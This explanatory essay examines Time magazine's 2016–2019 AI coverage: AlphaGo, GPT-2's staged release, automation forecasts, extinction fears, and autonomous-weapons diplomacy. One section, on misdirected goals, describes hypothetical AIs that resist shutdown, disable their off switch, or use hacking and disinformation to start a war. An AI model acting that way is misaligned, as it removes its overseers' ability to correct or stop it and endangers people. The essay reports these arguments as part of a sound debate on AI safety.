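# Time magazine's coverage of artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

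## How Time reported AlphaGo and GPT-2

Time is an American news magazine. Henry Luce and Briton Hadden founded it in 1923 as a weekly digest for busy readers, and in 2016 it still sold about three million copies an issue. Its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) from 2016 to 2019 falls between two events. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In February 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text-writing program called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. Between these events, Time also presented AI as a threat to jobs and perhaps to the human species (the subject of a special edition in 2017), as a weapon, and as a contest with China.

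Time changed owners twice in this period. In 2016 it belonged to Time Inc., which also published Fortune. Meredith Corporation, the publisher of *Better Homes & Gardens*, bought Time Inc. at the end of January 2018 and soon put the news titles up for sale. That September it agreed to sell Time for $190 million to Marc Benioff, co-founder of the software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynne. The couple bought it personally and said they would stay out of editorial decisions. Salesforce was already selling AI features to businesses, so Time now had an owner with a financial interest in AI, though its AlphaGo pieces all came out before the sale.

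No one at Time covered AI as a beat. Technology, business and foreign reporters wrote about it when it came up in their own areas, and the magazine filed its January 2016 story on AlphaGo under Business.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go is a Chinese game more than 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and each tries to wall off more territory than the other. Computers had beaten the best humans at chess since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but the best Go programs still played like amateurs.

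Go is hard for computers partly because it is difficult to judge who is ahead. A chess program can make a rough estimate by counting pieces. In Go, every stone has the same value, and a group's survival may depend on a fight that has not started yet. Strong players can judge a position at a glance but have trouble explaining how, so programmers have no rules to write down. DeepMind instead used deep learning, in which programmers train a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and millions of adjustable numbers. They give it examples and adjust the numbers until its outputs are close to the right answers.

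Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, describes the system's two main networks and how they were trained. The "policy network" takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability, high for moves a strong player would be likely to choose. The "value network" takes a position and estimates who will win. The researchers first trained the system on thousands of expert games, then had it play different versions of itself thousands of times and learn from the results, a method called reinforcement learning.

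The third part is a tree search, which looks ahead from the current position by following one line of moves and replies after another. At each fork, the program takes the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average result of the lines it has already tried through that move. The other is a bonus that grows with P/(1+N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If P is 0.4, for example, P/(1+N) falls from 0.4 before the first visit to 0.1 after three visits. The search therefore begins with the moves a good player would consider and gradually shifts toward those it has tried less. When a line reaches a new position, the program scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, then adds the score to the averages for the moves that led there. After following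 many thousands of lines, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo's result depended heavily on search. In the paper that announced AlphaGo, published in *Nature* on 27 January 2016, the DeepMind researchers reported that their networks without any search played about as well as the best existing Go programs, which were at amateur level. With search, the networks beat a professional.

### Time's article of January 2016

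Alex Fitzpatrick (2016) explained the AlphaGo paper to Time's readers the day it appeared, in a seven-paragraph article titled *Google's AI Just Did Something Nobody Thought Possible*. He correctly reported that a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go for the first time, and that it had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. He got several other details wrong or left them out.

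The article contradicts its own headline. Fitzpatrick quoted the researchers calling the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". People in the field had expected a program to beat a professional eventually, but not so soon.

He then described two programs, one that considers the state of the board and one that picks the next move. This is a fair sketch of the value and policy networks for a general reader, and he correctly added that both learn from experience. But he left out the search, in which AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves, using its networks to choose which ones to explore. This omission is worse than an ordinary simplification because he had explained earlier that chess programs map out the results of possible moves and that Go has too many possible positions for this to work. A reader would conclude that AlphaGo played by something like intuition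 instead of looking ahead.

Fitzpatrick also misstated the rules. He wrote that the aim is to capture the opponent's stones and that whoever has the most stones on the board at the end wins. The aim is to gain territory, as Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* explained in covering the same announcement. Under the Chinese rules that DeepMind used for the match against Lee, players score their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround, and the player who moves second gets 7.5 extra points as compensation.

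The number in the article is further off. Fitzpatrick gave Go's "sheer number of possible boards" as 10^761. The grid has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Only about one in a hundred of those is legal, which leaves roughly 10^170, the figure Google DeepMind gives. Time's number is too big by a factor of about 10^591.

Time's figure probably began as an estimate of possible *games*, which outnumber possible boards because many games pass through the same board. If Black has stones at two points and White at two others, for example, the players could have put them there in four different orders. The usual estimate of games takes about 250 legal moves at each turn and about 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360. The same calculation for chess, with about 35 moves a turn over 80 turns, gives about 10^123. Longer games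 raise the total quickly, and counting the orders in which stones could fill all 361 points gives about 10^768, which is near Time's number. The figure is wrong as a count of boards, but the error doesn't affect Fitzpatrick's point, since even 10^170 boards are too many for a program to try them all.

The most consequential error was in the description of the loser. Fitzpatrick wrote that AlphaGo had beaten "one of the world's best human players, 5-0", and did not name him. He was Fan Hui, a Chinese-born professional who had won the European championship three times, but the strongest players are outside Europe. Fan was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that runs to 9, while Lee, a 9 dan, had won 18 world titles. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), which covered the same announcement, gave Fan's name and title. The abstract of the *Nature* paper left out his name but called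 him the European champion in the same sentence as the 99.8% figure.

Fan had also played five faster, informal games against AlphaGo in October 2015 and had won two of them, so Fitzpatrick's word for the program, "unstoppable", was an overstatement. DeepMind had announced that day that AlphaGo would play Lee in March, because beating Fan did not settle whether a machine could beat the best. Time wrongly placed Fan among the world's elite and left out the coming match, so its readers had no reason to think the question was still open.

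The article ends by suggesting that experts might apply the technique in medicine and business. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expressed much the same hope on Google's blog that day, citing climate modelling and disease analysis. Fitzpatrick mentioned no dangers, and the closest he came was a joke about machines making the human mind look "quaintly antique".

### The match against Lee Sedol

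The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, for a prize of a million dollars. Hassabis (2016) posted the results game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind. Commentators who had spent their lives on Go found it beautiful or baffling.

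Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move was one that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. This may have happened because the search gives almost no bonus to a move with so small a P, so the program would have spent very little effort on what came after it. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network still put AlphaGo's chances of winning at around 70% on move 79 and dropped only around move 87, so the estimate did not reflect the mistake for about eight moves. AlphaGo won the fifth game after 280 moves, making the final score 4-1.

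Time's sister magazine, Fortune, covered the match as it happened. After the third game, Morris (2016) called Go the "uncrackable gold standard" for AI programming in *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*. Fortune (2016) reported the final score, Lee's one win and AlphaGo's early blunder in the last game. In *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, Janjevic (2016) quoted Lee as saying afterwards that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans".

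British papers went further into what the result might mean. The British Go Association's list of press coverage, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, includes an Observer comment piece calling for a new set of ethics, a Guardian editorial on how machines would affect people, and a New Scientist report of fear in South Korea. Within days, South Korea's government announced an $860 million AI fund. The match also made an impression in Beijing.

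The only Time piece found on AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol is a single paragraph published a year later. It is *Demis Hassabis*, Ray Kurzweil's entry on DeepMind's chief for the 2017 Time 100, the magazine's annual list of influential people. Kurzweil called Lee's defeat a historic milestone, reached a decade earlier than expected. He did not give the score, so readers would not learn that Lee had won a game or how he won it.

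Kurzweil raised safety, which Fitzpatrick had not, and his remarks are the only ones about risk in the two Time pieces found on AlphaGo. He wrote that every technology since fire had mixed promise with peril, and that Hassabis was "deeply committed to keeping AI safe" and a leader in setting ethical guidelines. He didn't describe a guideline or name a particular danger, so readers can't test this praise from the entry. Time disclosed at the foot of the entry that Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, DeepMind's owner. The Time 100 publishes tributes, often by friends and colleagues of the person honoured, so the entry should not be held to the standard of a news report.

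### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 included a warning. GPT-2 is a language model. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The text came from about eight million web pages, chosen because users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to them and other users had approved the links. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Without further training for particular tasks, it could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, though only in a rudimentary way.

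GPT-2 drew attention for its prose. In OpenAI's best-known sample, the program turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a plausible news story with an invented scientist. OpenAI said that this took ten tries, and that the program produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of spam and abuse. It published a research paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size. It later called this approach a staged release, in which smaller models come out before larger ones to leave time between releases to look for misuse.

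A search found no Time article on GPT-2. Much of the press called the model "too dangerous", a phrase that does not come from OpenAI's announcement. Wired's headline described a text generator "too dangerous to make public", and a Guardian column, quoted with some scorn in an Arrowsmith Press essay, was headlined "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse?" Other coverage kept closer to OpenAI's stated worry. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019), a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, started from Russian disinformation in the 2016 American election and pointed out that such stories had until then needed a person to write them.

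Many AI researchers disliked the decision. Some objected on principle because OpenAI had started as a non-profit that would share its work, as The Next Web reported that August. Another complaint was that outsiders could not test claims about a model they did not have, including the claim that it was dangerous. Some also suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I* gave readers two possibilities, a very dangerous AI or a "massive unnecessary PR exercise".

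OpenAI had already called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would at least limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the full GPT-2.

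OpenAI released the complete GPT-2 on 5 November 2019 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a study at Cornell University had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the score for the August version. The text was persuasive, as OpenAI had said, but OpenAI had not seen the feared flood of fake news in nine months. This is evidence against the apocalypse headlines, but weaker evidence against the original decision to withhold the full model, because that model was not available to misuse for most of those months.

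### News that starts from an announcement

DeepMind presented AlphaGo as a triumph with uses in science, and Time's article was cheerful. When OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a hazard, other publications ran fearful headlines. Each laboratory chose the day of its announcement and supplied the angle for the coverage.

AI usually became news this way. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard published by Oxford's Reuters Institute in December 2018, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that 33% of the sources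 in the coverage came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The researchers also noticed that the coverage tended to treat AI as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". Time's last paragraph, which moves from a board game to medicine and business, is a small example of this.

Time was not in the sample, and British coverage in 2018 is an imperfect guide to an American magazine in 2016. AlphaGo had also received more scrutiny than most of what companies announce, since *Nature*'s referees had examined the work. But Fitzpatrick relied on a single paper by the program's developers to judge how strong it was and how much that mattered. He quoted no outside researcher and no Go player, though any professional player could have told him where a European champion stood in the world.

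## Jobs and human extinction in Time's 2017 special edition

The longest Time publication on AI found from these years is a 96-page newsstand book, *Artificial Intelligence: The Future of Humankind*. Time-Life (2017), which began as Time Inc.'s book division, published it on 29 September 2017. It contained a history of AI, a glossary, a question-and-answer section, and articles on entertainment, education and communication. One chapter, "Caution: Robots Working", covered jobs, and another the military. The publisher's description gave examples such as instant translation, self-driving cars and a music system that can tell John Legend from John Lennon, but mentioned no dangers.

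The editors reused some material from Time and its sister magazine Fortune. The two magazines already shared articles online. In October 2014, for example, Fortune reprinted Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) from Time.com.

Matt Vella, a Time editor, wrote in the introduction that the book would not "try to scare you about the impending doom for humanity". He called evil AI a Hollywood trope and said the fear of it was ancient. He also wrote that the singularity, Time's word for the point at which machine reasoning exceeds the human mind, was "nowhere in sight". A more immediate worry for many Americans that year was whether a machine would take their job.

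### Where the 38% came from

Mother Jones told readers in a headline that they would lose their jobs to a robot, "and Sooner Than You Think", according to a round-up in The New Republic's *The Year the Robots Came for Our Jobs*. Many such stories that spring used a figure from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. In PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth estimated that 38% of American jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s.

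They were trying to settle a dispute between two earlier studies. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked machine-learning experts to label a sample of occupations as automatable or not. They trained an algorithm on those labels and used it to give every American occupation a probability of computerisation, so every bookkeeper in the country got the same score. They counted 70% or more as "high risk", and 47% of American jobs fell in that group.

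The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They argued that machines take over particular tasks, and that two people with the same job title may do different tasks. Using an OECD survey that asked individual workers what they did, they estimated a lower share of American jobs at high risk, 9%.

Berriman and Hawksworth reproduced the OECD's result but concluded that its method had wrongly shifted many jobs toward the middle of the risk range. They then wrote their own algorithm, using more of the survey's data about tasks, education and training. It put 38% of American jobs over the 70% line, compared with 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan.

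The share of jobs counted as high risk depends on how the scores are spread. If ten jobs each have a 50% chance of automation, none counts as high risk. If five have a 90% chance and five have a 10% chance, half count as high risk, yet the expected number of automated jobs is five in both cases. The high-risk share is therefore not a forecast of how many jobs will be lost, and a change of method raised it from 9% to 38% on the same survey.

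The probabilities also cover only what machines will be technically able to do. PwC stressed that employers might keep people because they are cheaper than robots, and that the law might delay driverless vehicles until someone settles who pays for a crash. PwC also expected new kinds of jobs to appear. About 6% of British jobs in 2013 were of a kind that had not existed in 1990. It expected still more jobs to come from people spending the extra income that automation brings, but called the net effect on employment "unclear". It was more confident that risk varied with education. In the UK, 46% of workers with no qualifications beyond the school exams taken at 16 were at high risk, against 12% of graduates.

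### From "at high risk" to "could steal"

Fortune covered the forecast on the day of its release. Its headline, *Robots Could Steal 40% of U.S. Jobs by 2030* (Jenkins, 2017), rounds 38% up to 40% and changes "the early 2030s" to 2030. It also presents a technical possibility as theft, although PwC's own title had used the word "steal" in a question.

Jenkins opened by writing that nearly 40% of American jobs "could soon be given to robots". He mentioned that incomes might rise, but left out the barriers to automation and the new jobs. He then listed the most exposed sectors as transport and storage (56%), manufacturing (46%) and retail (44%). Those are PwC's figures for the UK, but he didn't identify them as such. PwC's estimate for American finance and insurance, 61%, is higher than all three.

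The Los Angeles Times' headline, *Robots could take over 38% of U.S. jobs within about 15 years*, was almost as alarming, but its reporter explained the cost of robots, the liability problem and the possible new jobs. She also quoted the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, who said the same day that AI taking American jobs was 50 or 100 years away and "not even on my radar screen". Readers could see that the forecast was open to dispute.

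Fortune used the verb "steal" again in November, for a study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. Meyer (2017), in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, wrote that McKinsey expected 400 million to 800 million of the world's jobs to be automated by 2030. The two figures come from McKinsey's middle and fastest scenarios, and in its slowest scenario almost nobody is displaced. The last line of the article quotes Susan Lund, a co-author of the study, who expected "enough jobs for all of us in most scenarios".

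In its *UK Economic Outlook* (2018), PwC itself cut its estimates to two thirds of their earlier level to allow for the economic, legal and organisational barriers, which lowered the UK's figure from 30% to 20%. It now expected AI to create about as many British jobs over 20 years as it displaced, roughly seven million. Employment statistics alone can't show whether the original 38% was right, because a job that a machine could do may survive for years if a person does it more cheaply.

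### Time on automation

Time had already reported on "the automation jobless" in the early 1960s. Reuters' *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Robots Stealing Your Jobs* (2016) describes that report as a scare that came to nothing.

The Time articles found from 2016 to 2018 mention jobs only in passing. *Encounters with the Arch-Genius*, an early 2016 profile of the computer scientist David Gelernter, says in a single clause, without giving numbers, that machines are already taking over from factory workers, stock traders, data processors and "even news reporters".

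The only Time piece found that is mainly about automation was written for children. Time for Kids' *Robots at Work* has no date, but it describes a San Francisco restaurant that opened in 2018 with a burger-making machine. The writer gave McKinsey's range of 400 million to 800 million people and concluded that "there will be less work for human employees". The article does not mention that Lund had said nearly the opposite.

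The article is better on which jobs are exposed to automation. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, told the magazine's young readers that machines can do work that is routine, repetitive and predictable. The article adds that lawyers and doctors, like cashiers, do some tasks of this kind. This is the OECD economists' point about tasks, explained simply enough for a ten-year-old, and neither Fortune article made it.

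### The people who feared AI

Time's coverage of extinction began in December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The magazine published a list of five "very smart people" who agreed that AI could be humanity's downfall: Hawking; Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher; James Barrat, a documentary maker; and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist.

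None of the five built AI for a living. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) likewise complained that the press in general regularly reported warnings from public figures who were not AI experts. Yet Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, shared the worry, and Time could easily have found him. The magazine quoted a column in which Hawking imagined aliens announcing that they would arrive in a few decades and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. Russell and two others co-wrote the column, but Time credited only Hawking.

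The entry on Bostrom described machines that might "decide to eradicate humans" and ended with his phrase "a Disneyland without children", which Time presented as a picture of the world after humans had been killed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the phrase to describe an impressive economy run by machines that are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

Matt Peckham used the quotation in the same way in early 2016, in a graphic that placed seven well-known people on a line from "AI will benefit humankind" to "AI will doom us all". According to the Time contents page for that issue, they disagreed most about whether AI would be benevolent or catastrophic. The entries don't fit the line very well. Hawking thought AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and even the optimist Ray Kurzweil spoke of "controlling the peril". Most of them thought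 the outcome depended on what people did first, which a line from good to bad can't show.

The Gelernter profile ran in the same issue. Its writer divided the people worried about AI into "doomstruck Cassandras", "machine-hating Luddites" and a few who were neither. Gelernter objected to AI on the grounds that a mind needs a body and feelings, and that a computer without them would be a "zombie". He may be right, but this has little bearing on the danger, because a machine doesn't need feelings to do damage.

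### Hollywood and misdirected goals

Vella was right that films are full of evil machines. A short essay in Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) also blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the press. Time had helped to spread these images with a 2014 list that opened with "super-smart killer robots" and an AI that might exterminate its competitors.

Bostrom and Russell argue that a machine could harm people without malice. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is capable enough, it will try to get more metal and energy, harming people who are in the way, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping means fewer paperclips. Russell argued that a program that maximises some quantities and ignores the rest will often push the ignored ones to extremes. For example, a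 car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible has no reason to avoid making its passenger sick or hitting pedestrians.

Bostrom argues that even if a machine clever enough to outwit people knew that they didn't want this, that knowledge would give it no reason to do what they want if its programmers had given it some other goal.

Barrat's entry in Time's 2014 list came close to this. It quoted his warning that a goal-seeking system "will go to lengths we'd deem ridiculous to fulfill its goals". Barrat's concern was that the machine would keep its original goal, but Time introduced the quotation by suggesting that a chess machine "might get other ideas" if it became smart enough.

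Musk gave a clearer example to a meeting of American governors in July 2017, two months before the special edition. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), published in Fortune, reported that Musk imagined an AI using hacking and disinformation to start a war and so raise the value of defence investments. The AI has an ordinary financial goal and doesn't hate anyone.

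In Peckham's graphic, the physicist Michio Kaku proposed putting a chip in robots' brains "to shut them off". Russell objected that a machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. In 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues proposed making the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off only when the plan is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. This works only if the owner judges well and the robot is uncertain, and nobody in 2017 knew how to build that into a powerful system.

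The argument's weak point is that it assumes a machine that can skillfully pursue a goal across the whole world. AlphaGo could only choose moves in Go. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said after Musk's speech that AI was a tool and that the scheming machine belonged to fiction. "Tool" was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it leaves open what people might build later.

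### "Nowhere in sight"

Most experts would have agreed with Vella that the singularity was not close. Crowder (2017) summarised predictions, gathered by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that June, of when computers would be as capable as human brains. They ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years". Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, said in Discover magazine that most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected this to take at least 50 years. The article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), also carried Etzioni's reply.

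But Bostrom had written in his preface that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near. The urgency depends on how the time left compares with the time needed to prepare. If human-level AI is 50 years away and making it safe takes 20, people can wait 30 years to start, but if making it safe takes 60, they are already late. Nobody knew either number. Time had printed the joke about the aliens, which makes the same argument, three years before Vella's introduction.

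Walsh responded to Musk by calling him alarmist, but the two sides had much in common. Walsh was not too worried about superintelligence because "a healthy research community" was working on safeguards, and he expected it to finish in time. He was therefore relying on someone to do the preparation that Bostrom and Russell were asking for.

The stronger argument against them was that they drew attention away from more pressing problems. Etzioni called Musk's fear a distraction from jobs and weapons. Walsh wanted governments to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", starting with biased algorithms, threats to privacy and distorted political debate. Ford thought the existential worry was legitimate but at least 30 to 50 years off, and gave priority to the loss of millions of jobs. These were good reasons for a general magazine to give present harms more space. They don't show that the distant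 danger was imaginary, and a few pages on it in a 96-page book would have taken little space from other topics.

### An old fear

The old fear that machines will take people's jobs can be checked against history. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and new jobs have repeatedly appeared, though not always for the same people. PwC used that history, beginning with the Luddites, the handloom weavers who fought mechanisation in the early nineteenth century, but still asked whether machines that replace mental as well as physical work might break the pattern.

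There was no such record for machines more capable than people, because nobody had built one. Stories about golems and Frankenstein's monster show that the idea of a dangerous creation comes easily to us, which is a reason to examine it carefully, but they are not failed predictions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, also made an early version of the modern argument in *Science* in 1960. He warned that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt must be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

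### Time after 2022

Time published a stronger version of that argument in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In an essay for the magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about AI risk for two decades, argued that a proposed six-month pause on training the largest models was far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions at the time, everyone on Earth would die. He wrote that such an AI would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else.

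In September 2023 Time published its first TIME100 AI, a list of influential people in AI, and by then it had reporters assigned to the subject. A later special edition, again titled *Artificial Intelligence*, includes the articles "Golden Age or Existential Risk? AI Leaders Disagree" and "Could AI Engineer a Pandemic?" On jobs, the magazine ran the opinion essay "AI Will Devastate the Future of Work But Only If We Let It" (Rivlin, 2025).

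Vella told readers in 2017 that the singularity was nowhere in sight. In December 2025 Time chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. It described 2025 as the year when AI's "full potential roared into view", according to a headline on Fortune's *Time Inc.* page.

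## Time's 2018 report on killer robots

Six weeks after the special edition came out, diplomats in Geneva opened their first formal talks on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. Headlines often call these weapons "killer robots". Billy Perrigo, who later became one of Time's AI reporters, wrote *A Global Arms Race for Killer Robots Is Transforming the Battlefield* for the opening day of the second round, 9 April 2018. The article is much better sourced than Time's first piece on AlphaGo. Perrigo quoted two campaigners, a former Pentagon official and an academic critic, and got a statement from the Pentagon.

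### A forum where anyone can say no

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its members consider needlessly cruel or indiscriminate. The treaty covers each kind of weapon in a separate protocol, and members can add new protocols. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013, wanted a similar ban on autonomous weapons.

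According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017), the campaign's own account of the first formal round of talks, the meeting was postponed from April 2017 to August and then cancelled because members had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the money, paid later that year, and delegates from 86 countries met in November. They agreed to meet again, but the campaign called 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy, a phrase Perrigo repeated.

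He told readers that 22 countries backed a ban, that none of them was developing the weapons and that most had small militaries. He did not mention that the Convention works by consensus, so any member can veto a treaty, as Defense One's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) pointed out. A reader of Time might suppose that the campaign needed to keep adding countries until it had a majority. It arguably already had a majority for some kind of new law, since the Non-Aligned Movement, with more than 100 member states, had called for one in November. But Wareham reports that Israel, Russia, the UK and the US strongly opposed even a political commitment, and any one of them could block a treaty.

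The original version of Perrigo's article misstated which weapons the Convention bans. Time added a correction explaining that the Convention regulates landmines but does not ban them. Campaigners had tried to get a ban on anti-personnel mines through this forum in the mid-1990s, but the consensus rule left them with restrictions. Canada and other governments that supported a ban then negotiated a separate treaty banning the mines, which countries signed in Ottawa in 1997. The US, Russia and China did not join. Perrigo didn't mention that supporters of a ban on killer robots could take the same route, though their treaty would not include the countries most likely to build them.

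### What counts as an autonomous weapon

After four years of talks, governments had not agreed on a definition of killer robots. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy and then worked at a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that some people imagine a Terminator and others "a roomba with a gun".

The disagreement was partly tactical, because the definition determines which weapons a ban would cover. Norway's definition, given at the November meeting, was a weapon that can search for, identify and attack targets with lethal force and without human intervention. Some existing weapons come close to that. British military doctrine used a much narrower definition, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and no machine of the time could do that. China's definition was narrower still. At the end of the week Perrigo was writing about,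 it announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and described them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and a leading member of the campaign, proposed a narrower ban to Time. It would stop machines from performing two "critical functions", selecting a target and applying violent force, but allow everything else, from navigation to civilian AI. According to Perrigo, Sharkey also said the ban would not affect missile defences.

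But a missile defence system that fires by itself performs both functions, picking out an incoming missile and shooting it down faster than a person could react. A treaty that exempted such systems would need another test, such as whether the target is a person or an object. "Selecting" is also hard to define. If an officer sends a drone to hit any radar it finds in an area, the officer has chosen the kind of target and the drone has chosen the particular one. Sharkey's rule is much clearer than "autonomy", but negotiators would still have had to settle cases like these.

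### Did killer robots already exist?

In his headline, Perrigo describes the arms race as already under way. In the text, he more carefully describes the great powers as "at the starting blocks". His examples fit the text better than the headline.

In January 2017 the Pentagon released a video of 103 small drones flying over California as a swarm. People had launched the drones and set their tasks but did not steer them individually, though Perrigo wrote that nobody was in control of them. He also noted that they carried no weapons. The test demonstrated autonomous flying but neither of Sharkey's two functions.

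Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker, announced in July 2017 that it was developing a weapon that would use neural networks to decide whether to shoot. Such a weapon would meet Sharkey's definition if it worked as described. The evidence was the company's own publicity for a product it had not yet shown. Perrigo also wrongly called Kalashnikov the Russian government's main defence contractor. The company is known for rifles, and the air-defence firm Almaz-Antey was far larger.

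The best example is the Harop, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. Perrigo introduced it as "fully autonomous" and said it could dive at radar signals without human direction. Much later in the article, he wrote that it can also work under human direction, so it was unclear whether seven people killed in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 were the first victims of a killer robot. Someone who stopped reading halfway would conclude that killer robots were in service, although the full article leaves that unclear.

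A person probably guided the drone, though Perrigo suggested the answer was more uncertain. Armenian officials said it had hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front, and a bus gives off no radar signal for the autonomous mode Perrigo described to aim at. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s, would have been a better example because it hunts for radars without an operator choosing each one. By Sharkey's definition, at least one killer robot was therefore older than the campaign against them. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Time that her colleagues were constantly debating when to drop the word "preemptive" from their call for a ban.

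### Stigma or retaliation

Sharkey and Scharre disagreed about what stops armies from using a weapon they have. Sharkey thought a treaty would create a stigma. His example was the bombing of cities, which diplomats tried several times to outlaw before the Second World War. But "there were no treaties", he said, "and then it became normal".

Scharre objected that a ban has a chance only if the line between allowed and forbidden weapons is clear, and the talks had not found such a line. He also thought that countries will break a treaty when a weapon would help them win a major war, and that when they do hold back, it is because they fear the enemy will use the same weapon against them.

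The history of bombing supports Sharkey less than he claimed. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already prohibited bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase that delegates added with aircraft in mind. The rule did not clearly define "undefended", and air forces bombed cities anyway. This fits Scharre's view that law fails to restrain countries in a big war, and his point about sharp definitions.

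Poison gas is a harder case for both men. The main European powers had signed a treaty against using it, and they kept large stocks but mostly did not use them on each other in the Second World War, as Scharre would expect. But fear of retaliation protects only people who can retaliate, and the Syrian government used gas against rebels and civilians who had none. Perrigo observed that these attacks sometimes drew more condemnation than the bombs that killed many more Syrians, which is evidence of a real stigma. The stigma did not prevent the chemical attack that preceded the US, British and French bombing of Syrian sites five days after his article appeared, but it did lead to that punishment.

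Perrigo wrote that Scharre's approach implied a return to the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. That goes too far, since armies can deter each other from using a weapon without threatening to destroy each other's countries. A better objection is that deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against. It would work poorly against a terrorist group, or a state that could plausibly deny having sent a drone.

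The Pentagon told Time that it had "actively supported" the discussions and wanted them grounded "in reality rather than speculative scenarios". The U.S. delegation had submitted two working papers in November, but it said that it was too early for a ban and that it did not support any binding agreement. Pentagon policy required that weapons let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy did not define how much judgment was appropriate, and the government could change it on its own. The campaign wanted a similar requirement written into international law.

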